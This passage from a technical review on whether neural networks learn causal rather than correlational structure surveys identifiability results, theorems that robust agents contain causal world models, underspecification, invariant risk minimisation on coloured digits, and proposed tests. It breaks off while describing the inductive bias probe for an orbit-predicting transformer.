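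When these sufficient conditions fail, no theorem of this kind guarantees that a large model will find causal variables, but the failure doesn't prove that it can't. What it can find also depends on which variables the data separate. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of forks and knives, which usually appear together but should be treated as two things in a good representation. The pictures that help a learner distinguish them are those with only one of the two.

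### The same answer every time, or the right one

Independently trained networks often arrive at similar representations, but this doesn't show that they have found the true variables. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that earlier work often treated as one. A model is statistically identifiable if every optimal training run gives the same representation, up to a small error and a simple transformation such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if the representation from every optimal run matches the variables that generated the data. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because representations that are all close to the true variables are close to each other.

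A method can return the same variables on every run without recovering the causal ones. Suppose air pressure and a barometer reading are each rescaled to have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, will return their sum and their difference every time. Neither output is the pressure or the reading, and tampering with the barometer changes both outputs.

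For language models, consistency follows from the form of the last layer. The probability of word y after text x is proportional to exp(f(x)·u(y)), where f(x) is the final representation and u(y) is a vector for the word. Comparing y with a fixed reference word y₀ gives

log [ p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x) ] = f(x) · (u(y) − u(y₀))

If f(x) has M entries, then M words with sufficiently different vectors give M equations, which determine f(x). Two models with exactly the same probabilities must satisfy f(x) = A f′(x), with one matrix A for all texts. This derivation doesn't use any information about the processes that the texts describe. Nelson and colleagues extend the result to earlier layers, with an error that depends on how much the later layers stretch or squeeze distances. When they compared two runs of the small language model Pythia-160M, the best linear map left an average error of 13% of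 the representation's diameter.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that models whose probabilities are almost, but not exactly, the same can have representations that no linear map relates. For example, one image classifier might place cats next to dogs and another might place cats next to lorries. If both are nearly certain of the right answer for every picture, their probabilities differ only in how they divide the tiny remainder among the wrong answers. Nielsen and colleagues found such dissimilar representations in networks that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10 pictures, although in synthetic tests wider networks had more similar representations. The distance between two classes in a confident classifier may therefore be an accident of training and need not reflect even statistical proximity.

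To show that a consistent representation also matches the true factors, Nelson and colleagues assume that those factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and that the mixing roughly preserves distances. A white square sliding across a black background meets the distance condition because each small step flips the same number of pixels wherever the square is. An autoencoder that reconstructs such data perfectly, with a decoder that also roughly preserves distances, recovers the factors up to a rotation, and ICA then removes the rotation. This result is compatible with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which requires a restriction of this kind on the mixing. But independent factors have no causal arrows between them, so for a system like the barometer, the method could guarantee at most the recovery of the noise terms.

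### Tests on real data

Nelson and colleagues tested a plain autoencoder followed by ICA on four image datasets. They measured how far each entry of the representation followed a single factor, and the method scored 0.65 on average, against 0.59 for the best of three specialised methods. It scored below all three only on the robot-arm dataset, the only one made of real photographs, with 0.44 against 0.45 to 0.51. The researchers used the true factors to choose between training settings, so the problem of picking good runs without labels remains unsolved.

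Nelson and colleagues ran their most realistic test on microscope pictures of stained cells. Biologists had disabled a gene in some of the cells, and a classifier had to detect this from a large pretrained network's representation of each picture. Laboratory plates differ for non-biological reasons, so the researchers tested the classifier on plates not used in training. They measured the chance that it ranks a random altered sample above a random unaltered one. For cells with the gene MTOR disabled, this chance rose from 0.663 with the original representation to 0.690 when they rescaled it to remove correlations, and to 0.705 when they also applied ICA. Adding ICA after rescaling gave a modest but consistent improvement, between 0.004 and 0.025 for each of the six genes. This is indirect evidence about causal variables, because nobody knows the true biological factors and the test measures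 only whether the representation is useful. The researchers also acknowledge that their assumption about distances is hard to check.

Other recent work requires the learner to know less in advance. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, consider a hospital that predicts a disease from symptoms it causes and from other measurements that share hidden causes with it. Each causal structure calls for a different constraint on the representation, and the wrong constraint discards useful information. Their method tries three constraints and favours the one that the representation can satisfy while still predicting well. It identified the right structure in synthetic and semi-synthetic data. Like invariant risk minimisation, which looks for predictors that work equally well in every environment, the method aims to predict reliably and does not try to recover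 the individual variables.

Researchers regularly complain about the shortage of real-world tests. According to *CausalVerse* (2025), they either use simple synthetic data, where they know the true variables, or measure performance on real tasks, where they don't. The paper offers realistic simulations with known causes, which *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses because the true factors of real datasets are hard to label. The position paper *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption* (2025) defends synthetic tests but concedes that they can include only features that researchers already know how to model.

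The programmer of a simulation also decides in advance what the variables are, a choice that real pictures leave open. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that an object can be treated as a single thing or as a combination of parts, and that it is hard to state general conditions under which such coarse descriptions support a causal model. In a simulated kitchen, the programmer has already chosen whether a table is one object or a top and four legs. For a photograph of a kitchen, the right choice may depend on whether someone wants to move the table or repair it.

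## The theorem that agents robust to change must have learned a causal model

The strongest theoretical reply to the sceptics is Richens and Everitt's (2024) *Robust agents learn causal world models*. It proves that an agent that keeps making good decisions when its surroundings change must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. Identifiability theorems instead establish what a learner could infer from a given kind of data. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's architecture or training, so it covers neural networks.

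People often cite the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) for a similar claim. Richens and Everitt point out that it shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state. A controller that does the same thing in every state is such a function, even though it doesn't model the system at all.

### Regret and the range of shifts

In the setting of the 2024 theorem, an agent receives some information, makes one decision and gets a payoff U that depends on the decision and on the environment. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best achievable average:

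δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

A shift is an intervention on the environment. Richens and Everitt use "local" interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. Examples are fixing a lamp at "on", adding ten degrees to every temperature, or swapping on and off. These interventions are possible whichever way the causal arrows point, whereas making lamp Y copy lamp X would create a loop if Y already controlled X. The shifts also include mixtures, where the intervention is chosen at random, and hiding some of the agent's inputs. The agent knows which shift has occurred but gets no practice under it. Handling an unannounced shift would be harder, so it would require at least the same knowledge.

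Suppose an agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions. Then its decisions determine an approximate causal model, both arrows and probabilities, of all the variables that influence the payoff. With δ = 0 the model is exact. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow at most in proportion to δ. The theorem needs these assumptions:

- There are finitely many variables with finitely many values, and no causal loops. The variables include every common cause, though the agent need not observe them all.
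- The decision does not affect any variable that affects the payoff. A weather forecaster meets this condition and a driver does not.
- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment.
- Whoever extracts the model knows what the variables are and how the payoff depends on them.
- The environment is not one of a set of finely tuned exceptions, which has measure zero. In one exception, a variable changes how widely another fluctuates but not its average, and only the average matters to the payoff.

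Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. If she can rank these patients by risk without trial and error, and could do the same after any other such change, she must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

They also prove a converse. Anyone with the causal model can compute the best decision for every shift, and for any other payoff that depends on the same variables. So an agent that is robust in one task has enough information to do well in many others.

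### The point where the agent changes its mind

The proof recovers probabilities from choices, and a bet on the two lamps shows how. The lamps match on 90% of days, and a record of them cannot show which one drives the other. An experimenter switches X on and offers the agent either a ticket that pays 1 if Y is on, or a sure payment q. On average the ticket is worth

p = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1))

An agent with no regret takes the ticket when q is below p and the payment when q is above it. The experimenter raises q in small steps from 0 to 1 and notes where the agent switches from the ticket to the payment, which gives her the interventional probability even if she never sees lamp Y. With X turned on, the agent switches at 0.9 if X drives Y and at 0.5 if Y drives X. She then repeats the offer with X turned off. The switching point falls to 0.1 in the first case and stays at 0.5 in the second,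 so she can tell that X affects Y if the switching point changes with X.

The agent's regret for a wrong choice is the difference between q and p. An agent whose regret never exceeds 0.05 must therefore switch between 0.85 and 0.95 when p is 0.9, and between 0.05 and 0.15 when p is 0.1. These ranges don't overlap, so the experimenter can still be certain of the arrow. But if switching X changed Y's probability by less than 0.1, the agent might switch at the same payment both times, and the experimenter would miss the link. Likewise, the graph recovered in the general theorem can lack weak arrows, but it contains no false ones.

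Richens and Everitt's own proof keeps the payoff fixed and varies the environment. Suppose the agent guesses whether Y is on, and earns 3 for a correct "on" and 1 for a correct "off". With probability m the experimenter switches X on and leaves Y alone, and otherwise she switches Y off. If p is the probability that Y is on when she switches X on, then Y is on with probability mp overall. "On" is therefore the better guess when 3mp > 1 − mp, or m > 1/(4p). The agent changes its guess at about m = 0.28 if p is 0.9, and at m = 0.5 if p is 0.5. Because the payoff is fixed, the agent only has to cope with changes in the environment and does not need to be good at many different bets.

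With more variables, the experimenter starts with those that affect the payoff directly and works backwards. Once she knows how C₁ affects the payoff, she fixes everything except C₁ and its cause C₂, and the agent's switching point gives her an equation with one unknown. The same step then works for the causes of C₂. The agent's decisions carry information even about variables it never observes, provided they influence the payoff. If Y causes X and the agent's payoff depends only on Y, the agent can bet optimally without having learned anything about X.

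Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. Their simulated agents chose at random whenever the worse option was within the permitted regret. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected payoff between the two decisions, the method correctly identified which variable caused the other about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used only two variables, but the result suggests that the conclusion does not depend on near-perfect agents.

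### The knowledge has to come from somewhere

The theorem is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, which implies that observations almost never settle every question about interventions, because Richens and Everitt assume that the agent is robust and do not say how it became robust. An agent that has only the record of the lamps cannot know whether to switch at 0.9 or at 0.5, so it needs results of interventions or an assumption that settles the causal direction.

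Learning to cope with shifts therefore involves a hidden causal discovery problem. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that rewarding an agent in many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model but does not guarantee that it can. The theorem is compatible with the sceptics' premise that ordinary prediction rewards any regularity, causal or not, but it rules out an agent that copes with every shift by relying only on non-causal regularities.

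A sceptic might also object, with some justification, that the conclusion is built into the premise, since making good decisions under all interventions already amounts to knowing their effects. In a later paper on goals, Richens and three colleagues say in a footnote that assuming low regret under interventions is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model". The theorem still adds something, because its premise concerns only one decision and one payoff, while its conclusion covers every causal relation upstream of that payoff, including relations between hidden variables.

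### Agents that can reach many goals

The later paper, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), varies the agent's goals but keeps the same environment. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other. In state s, action a leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and a world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

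A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, if it never acts at random, determine an estimate P̂ of each probability with

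|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof again relies on the point where the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose that pressing a button in state s leads to s′ with probability 0.7, and the agent will press it ten times, returning to s after each press. For a given r, the agent can aim for s′ to come up either at most r times or more than r times, and its first action reveals which. The chance of at most six is 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so as r increases, a perfect agent switches to the first option at r = 7. From this switch, an observer who knows nothing about the button can conclude that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More presses would narrow this range, which is why longer goals reveal a more accurate model.

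For P = 0.5, a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.105. The same bound holds for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at a depth of 451, so even a poor agent must model its environment well if its goals are long enough. But for a rare event with P = 0.01, the first agent's estimate could be wrong by 0.021, about twice the event's probability, so the theorem does not require the agent to encode how likely the event is.

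The result does not extend to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is perfect at every goal one step ahead, its behaviour puts no useful limit on any single probability. Such an agent only has to know which action is best. If one switch is more likely than another to light a lamp, it presses the first, whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.03 and 0.02.

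A language model outputs a probability for each possible next word, which makes its output a one-step model of text rather than a choice of this kind. The theorem does not establish that the probabilities also contain a model of the things the text is about.

Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to any of them. Even so, low average regret was enough in this small environment for the researchers to recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals.

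A world model in this sense can leave out causes. Suppose the state consists of the two lamps, and one drives the other within a single time step. To reach any goal, an agent needs only the probability of each combination of lamp states after each action, and these probabilities can be the same whichever lamp drives the other. But if someone cuts the wire to X, the agent has to know whether Y will still work. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. The 2024 theorem is therefore the better of the two answers to the complaint that representations are merely correlational.

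### Weaker assumptions and imperfect agents

Later work has removed some of the restrictions. The 2024 theorem excludes cases where an agent's decisions change its environment, as when a driver's decisions change the traffic she has to deal with. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that robust agents must have learned the causal model in these cases too, and apply the result to tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state.

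*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem about goals to agents that act partly at random. Such agents must also represent their environment, but the model an observer can extract from them is less accurate. The paper compares this with primality testing, where the randomised Miller–Rabin test relies on familiar facts about modular arithmetic, while the deterministic AKS test draws on a deeper theory of polynomials.

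All of these extensions still require the agent to be competent over a very wide range of interventions. A variable with two values has four local interventions: leaving it alone, fixing it at 0, fixing it at 1, or swapping the values. Ten such variables allow more than a million combinations, not counting mixtures of interventions. Nobody has shown that a deployed AI system keeps its regret low over anything like this range in a realistic environment. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model, which is plausible, but their theorem does not identify which part.

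Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that one class of agents cannot meet the competence condition on goals at every depth. If a deterministic agent is suboptimal and chooses using only the current state and goal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal at which it does worse. Small deficits can compound. For example, an agent that is 1% less likely than the best one to complete each subgoal has 37% of the best success rate after 100 subgoals, and about 0.004% after 1,000. The theorem of Richens and colleagues still holds because it fixes a maximum depth, but a uniform guarantee over very deep goals is unrealistic for a real system.

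Lu and colleagues propose to test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. A shopping agent may need an accurate model of the checkout page and can be wrong about pages it never uses. They use goals whose best success rate depends on a single transition probability, and prove that an agent with a failure rate δ below 0.5 on those goals has an error of at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

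For P = 0.5, a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, this bound is 0.043, less than half the earlier 0.105. Its second term does not shrink as goals get longer, so the older bound is tighter beyond a depth of about 500. The procedure also needs the true transition probability as an input to check the agent against, so it can certify an agent in a simulator but can't establish what an agent knows about an environment that nobody has measured.

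### A model in the behaviour or in the network

Richens and Everitt say that an agent has "learned" a causal model if its policy is informationally equivalent to one. A lookup table could satisfy this definition. For the lamps, it might contain the entries "X switched on: take the ticket if q is below 0.9" and "X switched off: take the ticket if q is below 0.1". The table performs no causal reasoning, and no part of it represents the causal arrow. The experimenter could still infer the arrow from the entries, but she would do the reasoning herself, using variables and a payoff supplied in advance.

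With ten two-valued variables, a table of this sort would need an entry for each of the million combinations, while a causal model in which no variable has more than two direct causes needs at most 40 probabilities. A network with limited capacity that succeeded over the whole range would therefore probably have found something like the shorter description. This argument from compression is not part of either theorem, though. Richens and colleagues say their result proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. Researchers have to examine a network's activations to find out whether it has a separate internal model.

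The extracted model is still more than a convenient way to describe the agent. Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they had beliefs and preferences, but those beliefs can be completely wrong. Richens and colleagues note that one can even attribute a world model to an agent that acts at random. In their theorem and in Richens and Everitt's, however, the recovered probabilities have to match the real environment, because otherwise the agent could not have done so well.

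### Failure as evidence

The 2024 theorem implies that an agent without an accurate causal model must have high regret under some shift, however well it performed in training. Critics who believe that a network has learned only correlations must therefore accept that such a shift exists, and they can look for one. Showing that the network has learned a causal model is harder, because success on any limited set of shifts leaves others untested.

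A failure is evidence that an agent lacks a causal model, but it isn't proof, because, as Richens and colleagues point out, an agent with a good world model can still fail by planning badly. How the agent fails can help separate the two explanations. Suppose someone jams a barometer at "low" and tells a storm forecaster about it. With the figures used earlier for air pressure and storms, a forecaster with the right causal model would put the chance of a storm at 0.22 every day. One that has the right model but calculates badly might give almost any number. If it keeps giving 0.52, the correct figure for a low reading from a working barometer, it is probably still treating the barometer as a guide to the weather.

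## Tests that separate causal from correlational generalisation

A storm forecaster with the right causal model and one who relies on the barometer will make the same forecasts as long as the barometer works, so we can't distinguish them by observing their forecasts on ordinary days, however many we observe. Their forecasts will differ once the barometer jams.

Machine-learning researchers usually test a network by setting aside a random part of the data, training on the rest and measuring accuracy on the part they set aside. Any feature that correlates with the right answer in one part also correlates with it in the other. High accuracy on the held-out part is therefore evidence that the network has done more than memorise its examples, but it doesn't show which features the network relies on.

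### Equal on held-out data, different elsewhere

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. Their simplest example is an epidemic. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, each infected person infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days on average, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this rate but not β and D separately.

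An epidemic's early growth rate is 0.2 per day for a disease with transmission rate β = 1.2 per day and infectious period D = 1 day, and for one with β = 0.25 and D = 20. But the peak share of the population infected is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), which is 1.5% for the first disease and 48% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the same equations that had generated their data, but the forecast still depended on the value of D from which gradient descent started.

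They found the same problem in large networks. They trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet with identical data and settings, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. Average accuracy on held-out pictures was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Two classifiers typically gave different labels to about 16% of ordinary pictures, but to about 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. For a larger model, first trained on a much bigger collection of pictures, the figures were 6% and 25%.

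Many of these differences come from shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data without causing it and stop predicting it elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues credit *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) with observing that many predictors do well on ordinary test data but only some solve the intended problem. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) says that networks tend to learn easier features whenever those are enough to classify the training examples.

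*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives an example of why a shortcut can be easier to learn than the causal relationship. Suppose Y is a million times its cause X₁, and an effect X₂ is a million times Y. A network can predict Y with a weight of one million on X₁ or one millionth on X₂. When the training data fit both solutions, training tends to favour small weights, so the network will use X₂, and its predictions will fail when the link from Y to X₂ changes.

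Sometimes the best predictor has to use the shortcut. One skin lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks carried some of the doctor's judgement, which the picture of the lesion alone might not contain. In other cases the intended features would be enough, and the network could use either them or the shortcut. Retraining with new random seeds helps to separate the two situations. If the best predictor needs the shortcut, every copy should use it. D'Amour and colleagues instead found that copies varied widely when they trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed about equally well with human ratings, but the correlation between a version's gender associations for professions and the real share of women in them ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

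### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built an image dataset in which a shortcut, colour, predicts the training labels better than the intended feature, the digit's shape. They labelled handwritten digits from 0 to 4 as 0 and those from 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. They coloured each digit red or green according to its final label, but used the wrong colour for 20% of the images in one training set, 10% in another and 90% in the test set.

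Shape predicts the label 75% of the time in all three sets, while colour predicts it 85% of the time in the combined training data and 10% of the time in the test data. Shape influences the label and the label influences colour, and the test set changes only how the label influences colour.

| Network | Accuracy in training sets | Accuracy in test set |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
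| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

When colour and shape point to different labels in the training data, colour is right more often. The best predictor therefore ignores shape and scores 85%. The standard network scored slightly higher, at 87.4%, probably because it memorised some training pictures. On the test set it scored far below chance, but above the 10% that colour alone would give, so it must have used shape a little.

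The greyscale network did best on the test set because the researchers had removed the shortcut, colour, from its images. A high score on this test is evidence that a network relies on shape, but not that it has learned causal relationships.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation is designed to find the stable feature without having it specified in advance. It trains a representation Φ such that the same classifier on top of Φ works best in every training environment. Colour fails this requirement because the best classifier based on colour would give its predicted label a probability of 80% in the first training set and 90% in the second. The best classifier based on shape would give 75% in both.

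The practical version minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (∂Rₑ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The derivative is zero if the network could not reduce its loss in that environment by scaling its output up or down. For a network that relies on colour with 85% confidence, the derivative is 0.087 in the first training set and −0.087 in the second. For one that relies on shape with 75% confidence, it is zero in both. But the colour rule has the lower average loss, 0.42 against 0.56, so the formula favours shape over this colour rule only if λ is above about 19. The method's success depends on a number that somebody has to choose.

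Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models, a predictor that is invariant across the training environments stays invariant in new ones if the training environments are numerous and varied enough. They left open whether this holds for non-linear networks.

Two of the four inventors of invariant risk minimisation later compared it with careful standard training (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*). They trained 45,900 networks using nine methods on seven image datasets, and tested each one on an environment left out of training. When they chose settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, standard training averaged 67.0% accuracy, invariant risk minimisation 66.0% and the best method 67.2%. No method beat standard training by more than one percentage point on average, whichever way they chose the settings.

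On coloured digits, the result depended on how the settings were chosen. When they were again chosen using held-out pictures from the training environments, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and standard training 52.0%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose them using data from the test environment, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. All four scores are averages over tests on each of the three sets, so they are not comparable with the earlier figures. A model that uses colour scores well on held-out pictures from the training environments, so those pictures are a poor guide to which λ will discourage the use of colour.

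This comparison is strong evidence that the methods of the time added little, but it isn't evidence that standard training finds causes. In most of the seven collections, the environments differ in how the pictures look (photographs or cartoons, for example) but probably not in how a picture relates to its label, so the methods may have had few misleading associations to remove.

Other tests of invariant risk minimisation have also been discouraging. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original code on another set of coloured digits and found no gain over standard training, although a greyscale network worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical version of the method failed most clearly when colour had the stable relation to the label.

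*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the results are weak because a penalty for instability can raise the ordinary training error, which hurts predictions everywhere. It proposes applying the penalty only among solutions that already minimise the training error. Applied strictly, this would exclude the correct rule, shape, on coloured digits, because it fits the training data worse than the colour rule.

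### Five kinds of test

Some tests, such as coloured digits, change the data by intervention. Researchers have proposed at least four other kinds, and each can mislead in its own way.

| Test | If the model is causal | If it is correlational | Other reasons for a pass | Other reasons for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift produced by an intervention | Predictions change only where the intervention has an effect | Predictions follow the old association | Training covered the shift; another shortcut still works | The change hides needed information |
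| Counterfactual question with a computable answer | The answer uses what this case reveals about chance factors | The answer is the ordinary conditional probability | The training text contained similar exercises | Misread wording; a slip in calculation |
| Speed of adaptation | Few examples are enough when one mechanism changes | Many are needed, because several parts must change | The change happens to suit the model; extra pretraining | A poor learning rate; an unfavourable change |
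| A law reused in another task | The second task needs few examples and obeys the same law | The model learns it almost from scratch | The new examples taught the law; the model had read about it | Too little capacity; retraining did not draw on the law |
| Choice of experiments | The model picks experiments on which explanations disagree | It repeats familiar ones or follows correlations | It follows a fixed routine | Poor planning; unclear instructions |

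### Changing one thing at a time

A drop in average accuracy after a distribution shift is hard to interpret. A classifier may fail on pixelated pictures because they lack the detail it needs, whatever it has learned about objects. D'Amour and colleagues recommend supplementing such averages with contrastive tests, which alter one aspect of a single input and compare the outputs. If only a digit's colour changes, a network that relies on shape should give the same answer as before.

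However, the altered aspect may not be the only shortcut. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a version of the coloured digits in which colour depends on whether the label was flipped, rather than on the label itself. Colour alone is nearly useless for predicting the label, but it is very useful when combined with shape, because it helps predict whether the label was flipped. A researcher who checked only whether colour predicts the label on its own would miss this shortcut.

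Passing a test is also weak evidence if the training data already included examples of the shift being tested. Pictures from across the web probably include cartoons and snow, so a network trained on them may not need to extrapolate to succeed on a "new" set of cartoons.

### What would have happened

A counterfactual test requires a system whose mechanism is known, such as the two lamps with a fault that sometimes either reverses the signal from X or makes Y stick. Suppose that today X is on and Y is off. If X had been off, Y would certainly have been on with the reversing fault and certainly off with the sticking fault. A model that ignores today's evidence and uses the general association will assign a probability of 0.1 to Y having been on in both cases.

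A model that answers both versions correctly has used the description of the mechanism. It may still have learned to do so from textbook exercises, so it helps to vary the names, the faults and the numbers. If the model fails, asking it for the ordinary probability in the same wording can show whether it understood the description at all.

### Learning again after a change

*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) proposes telling cause from effect by how quickly a model recovers from a change. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and someone opens an umbrella because of rain on some days and for other reasons on others, 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones in all. One model stores the probability of rain and the probability of an open umbrella on rainy and on dry days. A reversed model stores the probability of an open umbrella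 and the probability of rain with and without one. Both models fit the data equally well.

If the climate changes and it rains on half of all days, the causal model has to change only the probability of rain, from 0.2 to 0.5. The reversed model, which predicts rain from umbrellas, has to change all three of its probabilities: umbrellas go from 0.26 to 0.5, rain given an umbrella from 0.69 to 0.9, and rain given no umbrella from 0.03 to 0.1. For variables with N values, the causal model has to change N − 1 parameters and the reversed model N² − 1. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with N = 10, which makes these counts 9 and 99. The causal model typically adapted faster, and its lead was largest during the first 10 to 20 examples. After enough examples, both models did equally well.

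In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) found exceptions to the rule. Adaptation speed depends mainly on the squared distance between a model's old and new parameters, which for the umbrella can be measured in log-odds. After the change in climate, this distance is 1.9 for the causal model and 4.9 for the reversed one. If the intervention is instead on the effect, so that the person opens the umbrella on 99% of days whatever the weather, the distance is 52 for the causal model and 41 for the reversed one, and the reversed model should adapt faster.

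*Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) describes another kind of change, to which both models adapt equally fast, so speed is good evidence only if the researcher knows which mechanism changed. Looking at which parts of the model changed also helps. In the experiments in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022), causal models adapted only slightly faster than other modular models, but they updated only the modules that the intervention affected. Ordinary networks have no such labelled modules, and their adaptation speed also depends on size, learning rate and earlier training.

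### A law on a new task

Kepler's and Newton's models predicted the positions of planets about equally well, but Newton's ideas also carried over to other problems, as the computer scientist Keyon Vafa points out in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025). Newton's law of gravitation also covers cannonballs and tides. A network that has learned this law from orbits should therefore need few examples to predict the force on a planet, and its predicted forces should fit one law across different solar systems. Vafa and his co-workers based a measurement, the inductive bias probe, on this idea.

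The main danger is that a network could learn the law from the second task's examples alone. To check for this, a network of the same design can be trained from random weights on only those examples. If it does as well as the network trained on orbits, the latter's success is no evidence that it learned any law from the orbits.

### Choosing the experiment

A model that represents which causal explanations are still possible should be able to choose an experiment that distinguishes them. For example, two lamps, X and Y, could be linked because X controls Y, because Y controls X, or because a hidden timer controls both. Switching X on and off while observing Y separates the first explanation from the other two.

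A correct conclusion is weak evidence that an agent chose its experiments well, because the agent could also reach it by running every experiment. Khanzadeh and colleagues, whose procedure discards causal models that predict interventions wrongly, found that choosing randomly among useful experiments also led to correct conclusions but took more experiments. They prove that if C explanations make different predictions and each experiment has two possible outcomes, any method needs at least log₂ C experiments in the worst case, which is three for eight explanations. If twenty experiments are available, an agent that regularly needs only three or four is choosing well, while one that runs all twenty may be following a routine.

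### The strongest design

A stronger design combines the tests, with the elimination procedure of Khanzadeh and colleagues at its centre:

1. Have a program generate a causal system at random and give the variables invented names. Nobody has written about such a system, and the program can compute every correct answer. For real scientific discoveries, the nearest substitute is a model trained only on texts from before the discovery.
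2. List the explanations that fit the training data, including the possible shortcuts, and work out what each predicts for every intervention under consideration.
3. Leave some causal links and some interventions out of the training data. Train several copies with different random seeds, choose all settings without looking at the test interventions, and check that the copies do equally well on held-out data.
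4. Run the interventions on which the explanations disagree most cheaply. Compare each copy's answers with the predictions of every explanation, so that a wrong answer can still reveal which shortcut produced it. Discard the explanations that fail and continue until the rest agree on all interventions up to a chosen cost.
5. Give the true causal model to one copy and ask it the same questions. If it still fails, the trouble probably lies in the wording or in its ability to calculate.
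6. Add counterfactual questions and a second task that obeys the same mechanism, along with an untrained network for comparison.
7. Finish with randomly chosen interventions, which may expose a mechanism that was missing from the list.

If every explanation on the list fails, the researcher at least knows the list was incomplete. The last step is for cases where a wrong explanation survives.

A perfect result applies only to interventions up to the chosen limit, on systems like those the program generated. A network could do well on invented systems, where the description names every variable, and still rely on the background to identify cows in photographs. A perfect result also would not rule out that the network is acting as a very large lookup table.

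## Whether accurate predictors learn the underlying mechanism: planets, lattices and Othello

Planetary motion is a good test case because we know the mechanism behind it. A network that learns to predict orbits might encode something like Kepler's ellipses, something like Newton's law of gravitation, or neither.

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a word, which made predicting an orbit the same task as predicting the next word of a text. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Compared with assuming the planet had not moved, its mean squared error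 was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

To find out what the network had learned besides prediction, the researchers used the inductive bias probe, which looks at how a network generalises from a few examples of a new task. It works as follows:

1. Choose a world model, which assigns each input to a state.
2. Generate many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state and is otherwise arbitrary.
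3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
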